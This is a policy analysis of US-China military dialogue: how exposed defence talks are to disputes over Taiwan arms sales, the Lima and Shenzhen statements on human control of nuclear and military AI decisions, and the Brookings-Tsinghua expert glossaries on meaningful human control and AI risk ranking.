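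In December 2025 the Trump administration announced an arms package for Taiwan worth $11.1 billion, the largest ever. China responded by cancelling a round of negotiations about a visit to Beijing by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, but did not repeat its broad cancellations of 2022. In May 2026 Hegseth accompanied Trump to Beijing, the first visit by an American defence secretary since 2018.

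Colby still could not go. People familiar with the discussions told the Financial Times that China would not approve his trip until Trump decided on another arms package, worth $14 billion and including Patriot missiles, according to Mint's *China blocks Pentagon official's Beijing visit over $14 billion US arms package*. In August Sing Tao Daily, a Chinese-language newspaper, reported that the trip was still blocked because Beijing was angry about the previous year's arms sales. It also said that the two sides disagreed about his meetings and that he hoped to speak at the PLA's National Defense University. If both reports are right, the visit had become harder to arrange, because Trump could still drop the pending package but could not undo the sale he had already approved.

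Other contacts went ahead during the dispute:

- On 28 and 29 May, officers held maritime safety talks in Hawaii.
- In August, General Yang Zhibin of the Eastern Theatre Command met Admiral Samuel Paparo of the Indo-Pacific Command in Canada.
- On 2 and 3 November, the crisis communication group met in Washington. A senior colonel from the PLA's international cooperation office led the Chinese side.
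- From 18 to 20 November, officers held further maritime talks in Shanghai.

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen during the Shanghai talks. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) calls the November meeting of the crisis group its fourth, whereas UA.News calls it the first. The Chinese defence ministry's count of four is probably right. UA.News also describes the meeting as the first since the September summit, which could explain the confusion.

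At that summit in Washington, Xi had called for regular dialogue between the militaries. Foreign Minister Wang Yi then said that both leaders had agreed to this, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Los Angeles Times special supplement about the visit. The militaries also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The AI dialogue was one of the eight numbered items in China's list of results, while the memorandum appeared in a closing paragraph, along with the search for the remains of missing American servicemen.

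The German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*, by Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk, reports that Trump had still not sent the $14 billion package to Congress by 9 November. The better contacts of 2026 therefore came during a delay that Beijing wanted, and they do not show how China would react if the delay ended.

### Why would China cut a safety channel?

Chinese officials treat military dialogue as dependent on political respect. Lin complained about the "political atmosphere" in 2024, and the defence ministry had made a similar complaint after the balloon incident. In his account of the September 2026 summit, Wang Yi defined respect to include each side's "core interests and major concerns", which for Beijing means Taiwan above all. On this view, PLA generals who discuss safe distances at sea with the Americans while the United States arms Taiwan are acting as if the main problem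 did not exist.

China also objects to the purpose of the safety mechanisms. Li Shangfu told the Singapore conference in 2023 that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to keep away from other countries' territory. After the Hawaii talks in 2026, a social media account run by the Chinese military said that good communication helps frontline troops avoid miscalculation, but in the same statement opposed "close-in reconnaissance and harassment targeting China", according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026). A rule that makes encounters safer mostly makes American patrols safer, because American aircraft often patrol near China's coast and Chinese aircraft rarely patrol near California.

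The worry is that a better hotline would lead the United States to fly more patrols. Suppose that one patrol in a thousand leads to a dangerous incident, and that half of these incidents become crises. If the hotline cut that share to a quarter, but also gave the Americans the confidence to fly twice as many patrols, the number of crises would stay the same. Beijing would see this as a worse outcome, because it would face more patrols and no fewer crises.

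This argument is coherent, but it holds only if American patrols depend on whether the hotline is working, and they don't seem to. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American planes in two years, more than in the previous decade. The main channels were closed for most of the second year, yet the Americans kept flying without the safety talks, presumably to gather intelligence and assert their right to be there.

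The same objection could apply to military AI. If the two sides agreed to warn each other about malfunctioning drones, a Chinese officer might worry that the US Navy would send more drones towards China's coast, knowing that it could explain away an accident. The agreement could limit this problem by requiring reports only after an incident and stating that a report does not excuse the flight.

### The American view

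American officials think these channels matter most when relations are bad. In May 2026, according to the Russian news site Mail.ru, Hegseth said that open lines between the militaries reduce the risk of miscalculation and are not a surrender by either side. In 2024 the State Department's spokesperson, Matthew Miller, said that China's decision to tie arms control talks to Taiwan "undermines strategic stability".

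In August 2022, the PLA fired missiles into the sea around Taiwan, which made an accident more likely than usual. That same week, China cancelled talks between the commanders best placed to deal with one. In a crisis, China's own ships and pilots would be at risk too, although a Chinese strategist could argue that the danger was useful, because Americans who expect no help in a crisis may be more careful about starting one.

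Both views assume that someone would use the channel in an emergency. After the balloon incident, the channels that China had not formally cut were of no use to Austin. But officers who have met every few months are more likely to take each other's calls, and each suspension interrupts those meetings.

### Does the pressure work?

Beijing can cut off talks to punish Washington for something it has done or to pressure it over something it is about to do. The cancellations of August 2022 were punishment, since Pelosi had already left Taiwan, though they might also have deterred later visits. The 2024 halt was partly meant as pressure, because Lin said that resuming the talks depended on Washington respecting China's interests. The pressure failed, as the $11.1 billion arms package of December 2025 was more than ten times as large as the four packages before the halt combined.

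Beijing was more clearly seeking leverage with the Colby visit, because Trump had not yet decided on the sale. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute told the Financial Times that Beijing would use visits by Colby or Hegseth to get the package delayed, divided or reduced. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA China expert, thought Beijing mainly wanted to spare Xi embarrassment by putting off any announcement until after his state visit in September. The package was still on hold on 29 September, after Xi's visit, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026).

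Beijing got the delay it wanted, but it's doubtful that military talks were the reason. There are at least three other explanations:

- The acting navy secretary, Hung Cao, told a Senate committee that the administration had paused sales to keep enough munitions for the war with Iran, according to WTOP News' *Taiwan’s government says US hasn’t notified it of any pause* (2026).
- Trump called the sales "a very good negotiating chip", so he may have been holding the package to get something from China.
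- Trump and Xi had more meetings planned. Analysts cited in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) thought that Washington might wait for that reason.

The order of events also makes it less likely that Colby's trip caused the delay. The administration had planned to notify Congress in February but postponed the notification after Chinese criticism, three months before the reports that Beijing was withholding approval for the trip. Chinese pressure probably affected the timing, but Trump had much more to gain from meetings with Xi and from trade than from sending Colby to Beijing.

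Glaser and Munk count the current delay in arms sales to Taiwan as the fourth major interruption in 21 years. They write that American worries about losing Chinese cooperation often caused these interruptions, and that Beijing takes the current one as proof that it has a say in the timing of sales. That would encourage China to keep using the tactic. Beijing has had less success in changing American language on Taiwan. In September Xi urged Trump to oppose Taiwanese independence, but in Shenzhen, according to Global Times, Trump said only that the United States does not support it, the traditional American wording.

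### What China cut and what it spared

China has cut off civilian as well as military talks to protest over Taiwan. Five of the eight areas of dialogue and cooperation it cancelled or suspended in August 2022 were civilian, including climate change, which has no connection with Taiwan. In July 2024 China halted consultations run by diplomats but left the military channels open, so the theatre commanders could speak two months later.

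China has protected contact between the presidents and talks on trade, neither of which was on the 2022 list. Biden and Xi met in Bali that November, and in 2026 the trade talks continued throughout the argument about the $14 billion package.

China may instead be withholding what Washington wants more than Beijing does. The Pentagon was pressing for theatre-level talks and openness about China's nuclear forces, and Americans wanted help with drugs and with returning illegal immigrants. China had much more at stake in trade and in its leader's meetings with the American president. This is an inference from a few cases, and Chinese officials have not described their choices this way. But it does explain the Colby case, in which the American official was seeking an invitation and Beijing had little to lose by refusing.

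Beijing's response seems to depend more on the general state of relations than on the size of the arms sale. China halted arms control talks in 2024 over about $1 billion in arms sales to Taiwan, but reacted more mildly, at least in its military contacts, to an $11.1 billion sale in December 2025. By then Trump and Xi had a trade truce and a series of summits to protect, which may explain the difference.

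### How exposed would talks on military AI be?

Talks between the defence ministries would be the most exposed to disputes over Taiwan. China has cut, refused or delayed such contacts in every dispute described here except that of July 2024, and the two countries may already have lost a chance to discuss military AI as a result. Glaser told the Financial Times that Colby could use his visit to open discussions on military uses of AI and on crisis communication, but an arms sale held up the visit. The topics were her suggestion, not an agreed agenda.

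In 2026, regular working meetings continued while a senior visit did not go ahead, which is somewhat encouraging for military AI safety talks. A group of engineers and officers that met twice a year, without ministers or press conferences, would give Beijing less to cancel in public. This would offer only limited protection, because China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 even though they are also working meetings.

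Talks led by the foreign ministries would not be much safer from suspension. The Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department handles military AI, and its arms control consultations with Washington stopped after one round because of a dispute over arms sales. Diplomats also led the first AI talks, and no more were held for two years, though there is no evidence that Taiwan was the reason. A dialogue covering both AI and nuclear weapons would probably stop too if there were another dispute over arms sales.

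The AI dialogue now runs through an economic channel, which is the channel best protected from disputes over Taiwan. China has kept it open through the largest arms sale to Taiwan on record. This is partly because the channel has no visible military members and does not deal with the PLA's weapons. It is more vulnerable to trade disputes, and The Straits Times reported that the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

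The $14 billion Taiwan arms package could soon test again whether Beijing will keep military talks going. In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on AI but also warned that the United States should do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). Glaser and Munk expect Beijing to be angrier the longer Trump waits to release the package. If China kept both the maritime talks and the crisis memorandum going after the sale, that would be the best evidence so far that it has begun to see safety talks as worth protecting for their own sake. China would probably cancel a new group on military AI too if it cancelled those contacts.

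## What has China agreed about human control of military decisions?

China has publicly agreed with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed this in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, and both governments published the commitment. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Xi agreed with Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions generally. Beijing has published nothing that specific about the Shenzhen meeting, so the Lima statement is still the better evidence of what China accepts.

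### What the two governments published after Lima

The presidents issued no joint statement, so the agreement exists only in each government's own account of the meeting. The White House published *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a formal readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), and, less than four hours later, a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

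| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same words, but "stressed" instead of "affirmed" | The same words as the American readout |
| Military AI in general | "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude when developing AI for the military domain" |
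| Risks of AI | Address them and improve AI safety | Nothing on risks; more international cooperation and "AI for good for all" | Deal with them and make AI safer |

The three accounts of the nuclear weapons commitment match almost word for word, and all attribute it to both presidents. The sentence on military AI in general has weaker Chinese backing, because the ministry included it only in the spokesperson's overview and not in the formal readout. It also requires little of either government, since every government considers its own weapons programme prudent.

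All three accounts place the nuclear sentence in a passage about AI, so its purpose is clear, but the sentence itself does not contain the word "AI". Taken literally, it would also forbid a launch triggered by a simple timer. Some headlines, including Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* (2024), made the agreement sound broader than it was. A missile that used AI to steer itself would not break the agreement, as long as a person had decided to launch it.

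### How China came to accept the wording

Earlier that year, China had refused to commit to reserving nuclear decisions for humans. The White House had disclosed this by the time of the Seoul summit in September, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council had said that summer that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon", and that all countries should sign up to this. China then declined the Seoul blueprint, which had a clause on human control of nuclear decisions. Experts had told GZERO that China avoided direct official statements about nuclear weapons, though it had told the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control.

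Two months later Xi agreed, after months of reported resistance, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that it was the first time China had made such a statement. Reporters in Lima asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether China's position had changed. He replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," according to The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The presidents had met at Woodside, near San Francisco, a year before. Sullivan left the reporters "to fill in the gaps", and neither government has published its drafts.

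Chhabra wanted autonomous systems kept away from the decision, but the Lima sentence only keeps humans in control of it. The Americans therefore probably settled for less than their own stated policy.

It also suited Beijing to treat the subject as a question of AI rather than arms control. China had halted arms control talks with Washington in July over US arms sales to Taiwan. Sullivan explained that arms control deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while nuclear risk reduction aims to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. Xi could accept a principle meant to prevent mistakes without discussing the size of China's arsenal or appearing to back down on the halted talks.

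### The steps of a nuclear decision

Neither government defined "the decision to use nuclear weapons" in its account. The decision comes late in a long series of steps carried out by sensors, software and people. The table takes the example of a country that fears it is under missile attack and applies the plain meaning of the Lima sentence to each step.

| Step | What happens | What AI could do | Does the Lima sentence require a person? |
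|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites and radars pick up heat, movement and signals | Filter out noise and point the sensors | No |
| Warning | Operators judge whether the signals mean an attack | Classify the signals and raise the alarm | No |
| Analysis | Staff estimate how many missiles are coming, where they will land and which forces will survive | Produce the estimates | No |
| Advice | Staff give the leader options | Draft and rank the options | No |
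| Decision | The leader chooses whether to use nuclear weapons, and against what | Supply information, but not make the choice | Yes |
| Transmission | The order travels to the launch crews with codes that prove it is genuine | Route the message around damaged links | Only to prevent software from sending an order nobody gave |
| Launch | The crews check the codes and fire | Prepare and guide the missile | Unclear |

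AI can therefore do most of the work before the decision and much of it afterwards. A leader with only a few minutes to choose depends almost entirely on the earlier steps. Suppose that warning software examines 10,000 suspicious signals a year, catches every real attack, and mistakes one in every 10,000 harmless signals for an attack. If a real attack comes once in a thousand years, the software would raise about 1,001 alarms in that time, and 1,000 of them would be false. An adviser could truthfully tell the leader that the software correctly dismisses 99.99% of harmless signals. But a leader who launched because of an alarm alone would almost certainly be starting a nuclear war by mistake, even though a human would have made the decision, as Xi and Biden agreed.

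In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false. His job was to assess warnings, and only leaders far above him could have ordered a launch, so a government could replace an officer in his post with software without breaking the Lima commitment.

A leader could also decide in advance, by having a computer programmed to launch missiles if it detected nuclear explosions in the capital and nobody at headquarters answered. A human would have made the decision, perhaps weeks earlier, but nobody would control it at the time of launch. The phrase "maintain human control" counts against such a system because it suggests control that lasts until the launch, though a government that wanted one could dispute that reading.

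The agreement does not cover conventional attacks on nuclear forces, so the United States could comply with it and still build the missile-hunting AI that Chinese analysts fear. Some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If software chose to fire one with a conventional warhead, the launch would not be a use of nuclear weapons, but the country under attack might not know that until the missile landed.

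### Why did Beijing agree?

The foreign ministry gave no reason for the change in either of its accounts, and Sullivan told reporters they would have to ask Beijing. The easiest explanation to support is that China gave up very little by making the promise. Sullivan did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, so Xi was not giving up a known programme. China also promises never to use nuclear weapons first. A country that plans to retaliate after an attack has more time to decide than one that plans to launch before the enemy's warheads land, so it gains less from letting a machine decide. China would be giving up more if it prepared to launch on warning.

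The promise also fits what is known of Chinese practice. The PLA's command is centralised, and Yuan found distrust of AI in nuclear command among Chinese analysts.

Status may also help explain why China agreed in Lima but not in Seoul. In Lima, Xi listed seven lessons from the previous four years, and the third was that the two countries should treat each other as equals. According to the spokesperson's overview, Xi met Biden "upon request", which implies that Biden asked for the meeting. In Seoul, China would have been one of dozens of signatories.

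None of these reasons explains the timing. The promise would have required just as little of China at Woodside in 2023 and fitted Chinese practice just as well, and Xi and Biden met there as equals too. The refusal that the White House disclosed in the summer of 2024 came before Seoul, so Beijing was not objecting only to a text with dozens of signatories.

Several things changed that year. The two governments held AI talks in Geneva, which gave officials a chance to work on wording. Biden was also about to leave office. Xi said in Lima that China was ready to work with the next administration, and he may have wanted to leave the relationship in good order for Trump. But a promise to a president with nine weeks left would not get China much in return, and Sullivan said he had no assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward. The simplest explanation is that negotiators spent a year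 looking for wording narrow enough for Beijing to accept, though without the drafts this is a guess.

### Does a promise nobody can check change anything?

Sceptics have a strong case that the Lima statement changed nothing in either country's forces. It doesn't provide for inspections, which would be very hard to carry out. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a general is judging a warning himself or approving whatever a computer recommends. Even if China let American inspectors into its command bunkers, it could change the software after the inspectors left. The United States would have just as much trouble proving its own compliance.

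Little has followed from the statement. The next official AI talks took place almost two years later, and there is no clear sign that the arms control consultations have resumed. Sullivan had called the statement a place to "start somewhere" and a foundation for working together on nuclear risk and AI safety. He said that responsible nuclear powers had an obligation to take further steps, but that he was not predicting any and that it would be up to China.

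His best argument for the statement was about the longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in those areas. The statement had some value against that danger, because it showed that Xi would join an American president in endorsing a principle about China's most sensitive weapons. An American negotiator can now ask what the PLA does to keep humans in control, and Chinese officials can't reply that the subject is not Washington's concern, though they can still decline to answer. The statement is weak as a safety measure but fairly strong evidence of receptivity, since China had refused the same kind of commitment only months before.

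### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent described a much wider agreement on CNBC. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report of his words, in which "SI" (super intelligence) means AI. He described the agreement in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
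- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

He seems to have treated these as one commitment, but they would have different effects.

| Case | Any military decision | No autonomy in major actions | No major operation launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software ranks targets and an officer approves each strike | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| An admiral orders a blockade, and drones then choose which boats to fire on | Forbidden | Forbidden, if their attacks count as part of a major action | Allowed |
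| A patrol drone fires on a fishing boat by itself | Forbidden | Allowed, if one shot is not a major action | Allowed |
| A ship's gun automatically shoots down an incoming missile | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |

The leaders probably did not mean the first version literally. Both navies have guns that can shoot down missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow, and neither is likely to give them up. The other two versions use the word "major", which nobody has defined. Under either of them, a drone that fired on a fishing boat might not break the promise, though such a small accident could begin a crisis between the two countries.

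"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which the Lima statement uses. An officer who presses a button whenever a light turns green is involved but doesn't control the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless the two sides define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also thinks researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said.

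Bessent was in a good position to know what the presidents had said, because he travelled with Trump and leads the American side of the AI dialogue (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). But Trump's own remarks were much vaguer. He told NBC that he and Xi agreed it was good to set some limits on AI, at least minimal ones, according to a report for the Hong Kong news site HK01 (張, 2026, *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*). When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, Trump replied that they had not discussed definitions, and he did not mention military decisions in that exchange. At the same summit he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, 2026, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*).

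### What Xi said in 2026

The Chinese record of Xi's words is consistent, but none of it is specifically about weapons. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump at the White House on 24 September that the two countries competed in AI but had even more room to cooperate, and that they should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He said they could continue their AI dialogue, discuss risks and benefits, and work together to prevent misuse. He also called for maintaining human control over AI technology so that it would serve human progress.

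In Shenzhen eight weeks later, Xi said China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua. Rediff (2026) quotes an English version with "security risks" instead. The Chinese word, 安全 (*anquan*), covers both safety and security, so Xi could have meant faulty software, hackers or both.

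Xi's sentence does not necessarily include Bessent's, even though military AI is a kind of AI, because keeping AI under human control can mean different things. It can mean that humanity should not lose its power over very capable machines, or that an officer should approve each attack. A government could sincerely support the first and still launch a drone that chooses its own targets for an hour, because it would regard the drone as a weapon carrying out its commanders' orders. China's demand that all relevant weapon systems be under human control is closer to the second meaning, but Xi did not repeat that demand in either report.

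The Chinese report also presents human control as Xi's proposal, something both countries "should" ensure, rather than as something the two presidents agreed. They agreed on an action plan for what the two governments call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Xinhua said Trump wanted closer cooperation on super intelligence, but did not report any view from him on human control. In 2024, by contrast, the foreign ministry had attributed the sentence about nuclear weapons to "the two Presidents".

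### Has China confirmed Bessent's account?

No Chinese official appears to have publicly confirmed or denied it by early December 2026. In 2024, by contrast, China's foreign ministry published the sentence on military AI within hours of leaving it out of the formal readout.

At least three explanations fit this silence. Xi may have said only what Xinhua reported, and Bessent may have put it in military terms. Xi may have agreed to the military principle in conversation but not wanted to publish it before officials had worked out what it meant. Or Trump may have stated the principle and taken Xi's lack of objection as agreement.

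China's silence is modest evidence that Bessent's account was not badly wrong. Beijing was willing to contradict Washington that week, since two of its ministries had just attacked the new American rule on AI chips. Its spokespersons could have corrected Bessent if he had attributed to Xi something that China opposed. But they had little reason to spoil a friendly summit over a principle close to China's own policy, and silence left China free to interpret the principle later.

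Most likely, Xi agreed to something general and the phrase "major military actions" is American wording. It would be a mistake to treat that phrase as a Chinese commitment until a Chinese official uses it.

### The declaration with Russia

Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen that day, and the three did issue a written text. It has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war, and does not mention AI. Xinhua published it as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and the White House as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

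In the fourth point, the leaders "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces the sentence to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who issued it in Geneva in 1985. China, the United States, Russia, Britain and France repeated it in January 2022, less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine. The three governments also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no date, place or agenda.

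Trump, Xi and Putin did not promise talks on reducing their nuclear arsenals, which Trump has wanted since his first term. China has consistently refused such talks because it has far fewer warheads than either the United States or Russia. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A News reported that Bessent told CNBC there had also been a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons, but none of it appears in the declaration.

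The declaration would have been an obvious place to repeat the Lima sentence and bring Russia into it, but nobody outside the talks knows whether anyone suggested this. Russia might have objected, since both it and the United States voted against the UN resolution on human control of nuclear command. The absence of the sentence therefore doesn't show that China has changed its mind. The Chinese and American governments were able to agree on a written text in Shenzhen, but it did not include human control of military AI.

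### Lima and Shenzhen compared

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions, or only "major" ones, depending on which of Bessent's sentences one takes |
| What humans must do | Control the decision | Be involved |
| Text | Nearly identical sentences in both governments' accounts | None; an American official's remarks on television |
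| Chinese confirmation | The foreign ministry, within hours | None found; Xinhua reported Xi's more general words |
| Follow-up | Almost none | An action plan for the whole relationship; nothing announced on military decisions |

If Bessent's version were a real agreement, as Lima is, it would be the more important of the two. A war between the two countries would probably begin with conventional weapons, and militaries already use AI far more in conventional forces than anyone has reported in nuclear command. Bessent's version would also cover nuclear weapons, since a nuclear strike is a major military action by any definition, but its word "involved" is weaker than Lima's wording.

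But the Lima agreement is firmer because Beijing published it and would be embarrassed to abandon it. China confirmed the limit that affected its forces least, just as it endorsed the vaguest text at the military AI summits and declined the more detailed ones.

The two governments could settle the status of the Shenzhen understanding fairly easily by including a sentence on human control of military decisions in the action plan their officials now have to write. Wang Yi said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level, and Xi told Trump their teams' communication needed to keep up with the presidents'. If the plan includes such a sentence, the Chinese text will matter most, especially whether it uses 控制 (control) or only 参与 (involvement), and whether it is limited to "major" actions.

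## What have Chinese experts supported in unofficial talks?

Chinese experts have supported more in unofficial talks than Beijing has accepted officially. They have backed advance notice of AI deployments and human control of some strategic weapons besides nuclear ones, and one has suggested that the two countries might someday share some testing practices. The experts who made these proposals are civilians. Their writing is good evidence of what an informed person in China may advocate, but weak evidence of what the PLA would do.

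### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua's CISS have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have also sponsored it (Noema, *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*). The two teams had met 14 times by June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). They meet in third countries, but met online during the pandemic (Brookings, 2025). The dialogue has outlasted every suspension of official military talks since 2022.

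Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the first three rounds with John Allen, then president of Brookings and a retired general who had commanded US forces in Afghanistan. The participants discussed which targets and data should be off limits for AI weapons, according to the South China Morning Post. Fu later told a forum at Tsinghua that experts considered the weaponisation of AI inevitable, so governments had to find a way to govern it. She called for a "very inclusive international governance committee" to work out norms. She was asking for governance rather than a ban, and like Chinese diplomats at the UN, she wanted many countries to write the rules.

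The Chinese team includes people with military backgrounds. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) lists 14 members of its working group on terminology. Two are retired senior colonels, Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling, who both worked at the PLA's National Defense University. Two others, Zhu Qichao and Xie Haibin, are professors at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. They probably needed permission to take part, so somebody in the military presumably thought the project acceptable.

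### Why the two sides wrote separate glossaries

Early in the dialogue, participants were unsure what the other side meant by basic terms, so they decided that each team would define the same terms separately and publish its definitions. The two sides share a list of terms more than they share definitions, though China Daily reported that Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief on the American team, called the result a shared glossary. Dong Ting of CISS told the newspaper that the aim was to understand "why we define things differently".

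The American team published its first definitions on 30 August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026 (Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024)). The nine terms followed the dialogue's 12th round, in Munich in February 2025. The teams proposed 20 terms about AI risks there, and each later defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). At that pace, agreeing on rules for one class of weapon could take years.

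Neither glossary is official. The American experts borrowed many definitions from Pentagon documents, and the Chinese experts used the PLA's 2011 dictionary and Chinese technical standards. For "autonomous weapons", the most contested term, the Chinese experts mostly repeated the government's 2022 working paper, including its division of weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

### Two meanings of "meaningful human control"

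The Chinese team notes that "meaningful human control" is a scholars' term, not an official military one. It takes the phrase to mean that humans confirm what a weapon does at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes. The American team lists three conditions: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure that the action is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, along with the operators' training, make control effective.

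Two invented weapons would pass one definition and fail the other:

| Weapon | Chinese experts' definition | American experts' definition |
|---|---|---|
| A coastal missile battery whose software marks ships with a red box. An officer confirms the target and the launch, but sees no other data, and nobody has tested the software at night. | Met: a human confirms each critical step | Not met: the officer knows too little and the testing is inadequate |
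| A well-tested munition that a trained officer sends to an area where he knows there are only enemy radars. It picks one and attacks half an hour later, without asking him. | Not met: nobody confirms the target before the strike | Probably met: the officer made an informed decision to use a tested weapon |

If officials signed a promise of "meaningful human control" without settling this difference, each side could in good faith accuse the other of breaking it. In talks on testing, an American who asked how the PLA ensures meaningful control would expect to hear about trials and training, while a Chinese officer could answer fully by explaining who approves a strike. The Chinese experts include verification and validation in their definition of an AI system's life cycle, but they treat testing as a separate subject from control. Beijing's papers are likewise more specific about control than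 about testing.

The Chinese definition is also stricter than Beijing's policy in one respect. The government says humans must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, whereas the experts, including the two retired officers, describe a human confirming the target before each strike. But they were defining a phrase and did not say the PLA should adopt this standard.

A later pair of definitions matters for the AI incident channel. The Americans define "loss of control" as humans being unable to direct or oversee a system. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law on the Chinese team, also includes cases in which the system fails to pursue the goals humans intended (Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025)). If a drone mistook a bus for a tank and attacked it, but flew home when its operator recalled it, Li's definition would cover the accident.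 The American one probably would not, because the operator could still direct the drone. If the two governments promised to report every loss of control, China would therefore have to report this accident, but the United States might not.

The Chinese team also attached a condition to another term. It wants people to be able to understand how an AI system works, but says that transparency "shall not be harmful to national interests". The American definition has no such condition, although the Pentagon would certainly apply one in practice.

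### Which dangers should come first?

In November 2025, members of both teams published an exchange about how to choose which military AI risks to tackle. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed three ways to rank them. Governments could multiply the probability of an event by its seriousness, count the scenarios in which a type of system might cause a crisis, or start with the systems closest to ready for use.

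The first method is the most familiar, but nobody has good figures for it. In a hypothetical case, faulty warning software could start a war that kills a million people, and patrol drone accidents kill six people a year. If the software has a one in a thousand chance of starting the war in any year, the expected toll is a thousand deaths a year, and the software should come first. At one in a million, the expected toll is one death a year, so the drones should come first. Sisson herself says there is no accepted way to estimate such probabilities.

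Sun Chenghao of CISS agreed with her in his reply. He thought counting scenarios would also miss some dangers, because nobody can foresee them all. Ranking by readiness, he thought, could overlook a technology that suddenly matured. He proposed combining the two approaches. Governments would deal first with systems close to deployment, such as the drones in our example, while monitoring the rest, including the warning software.

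Sun then went well beyond ranking. He suggested:

- logs that record each type of error, and regular reports on cases where a system behaved very differently from what its makers expected, such as a drone misidentifying a target;
- advance notice of deployments, reports after operations, and joint crisis simulations;
- crisis channels with technical means of telling a real malfunction from a deliberate attack;
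- agreed "red lines" for military uses of AI that are completely off limits.

He also wanted the degree of human control to depend on the task. He thought a person should either approve each action or supervise and be able to step in when the task was nuclear command or identifying targets for lethal attacks. Some surveillance and logistics systems could gradually be allowed to run without constant human control, provided they were reliable and people could trace their actions afterwards.

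Sun wrote that asserting human control is not enough, because the control must be "demonstrable". He warned that in many systems the human role amounts to formal approval or symbolic oversight. This criticism applies as much to Beijing's standard sentence about keeping weapons under human control as to the Pentagon's statements. Sun didn't say to whom control should be demonstrated. If he meant foreign governments, he was asking for outside checks, which China has not offered for military AI.

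Xiao Qian praised Sisson's three rankings without choosing one or endorsing any particular priority. She was more interested in trust than in method, and wrote that a rigorous academic discussion of how to rank risks would be a constructive way to start a dialogue and would reduce misperceptions. That is sensible, since engineers from the two countries can debate a ranking without revealing what either military has.

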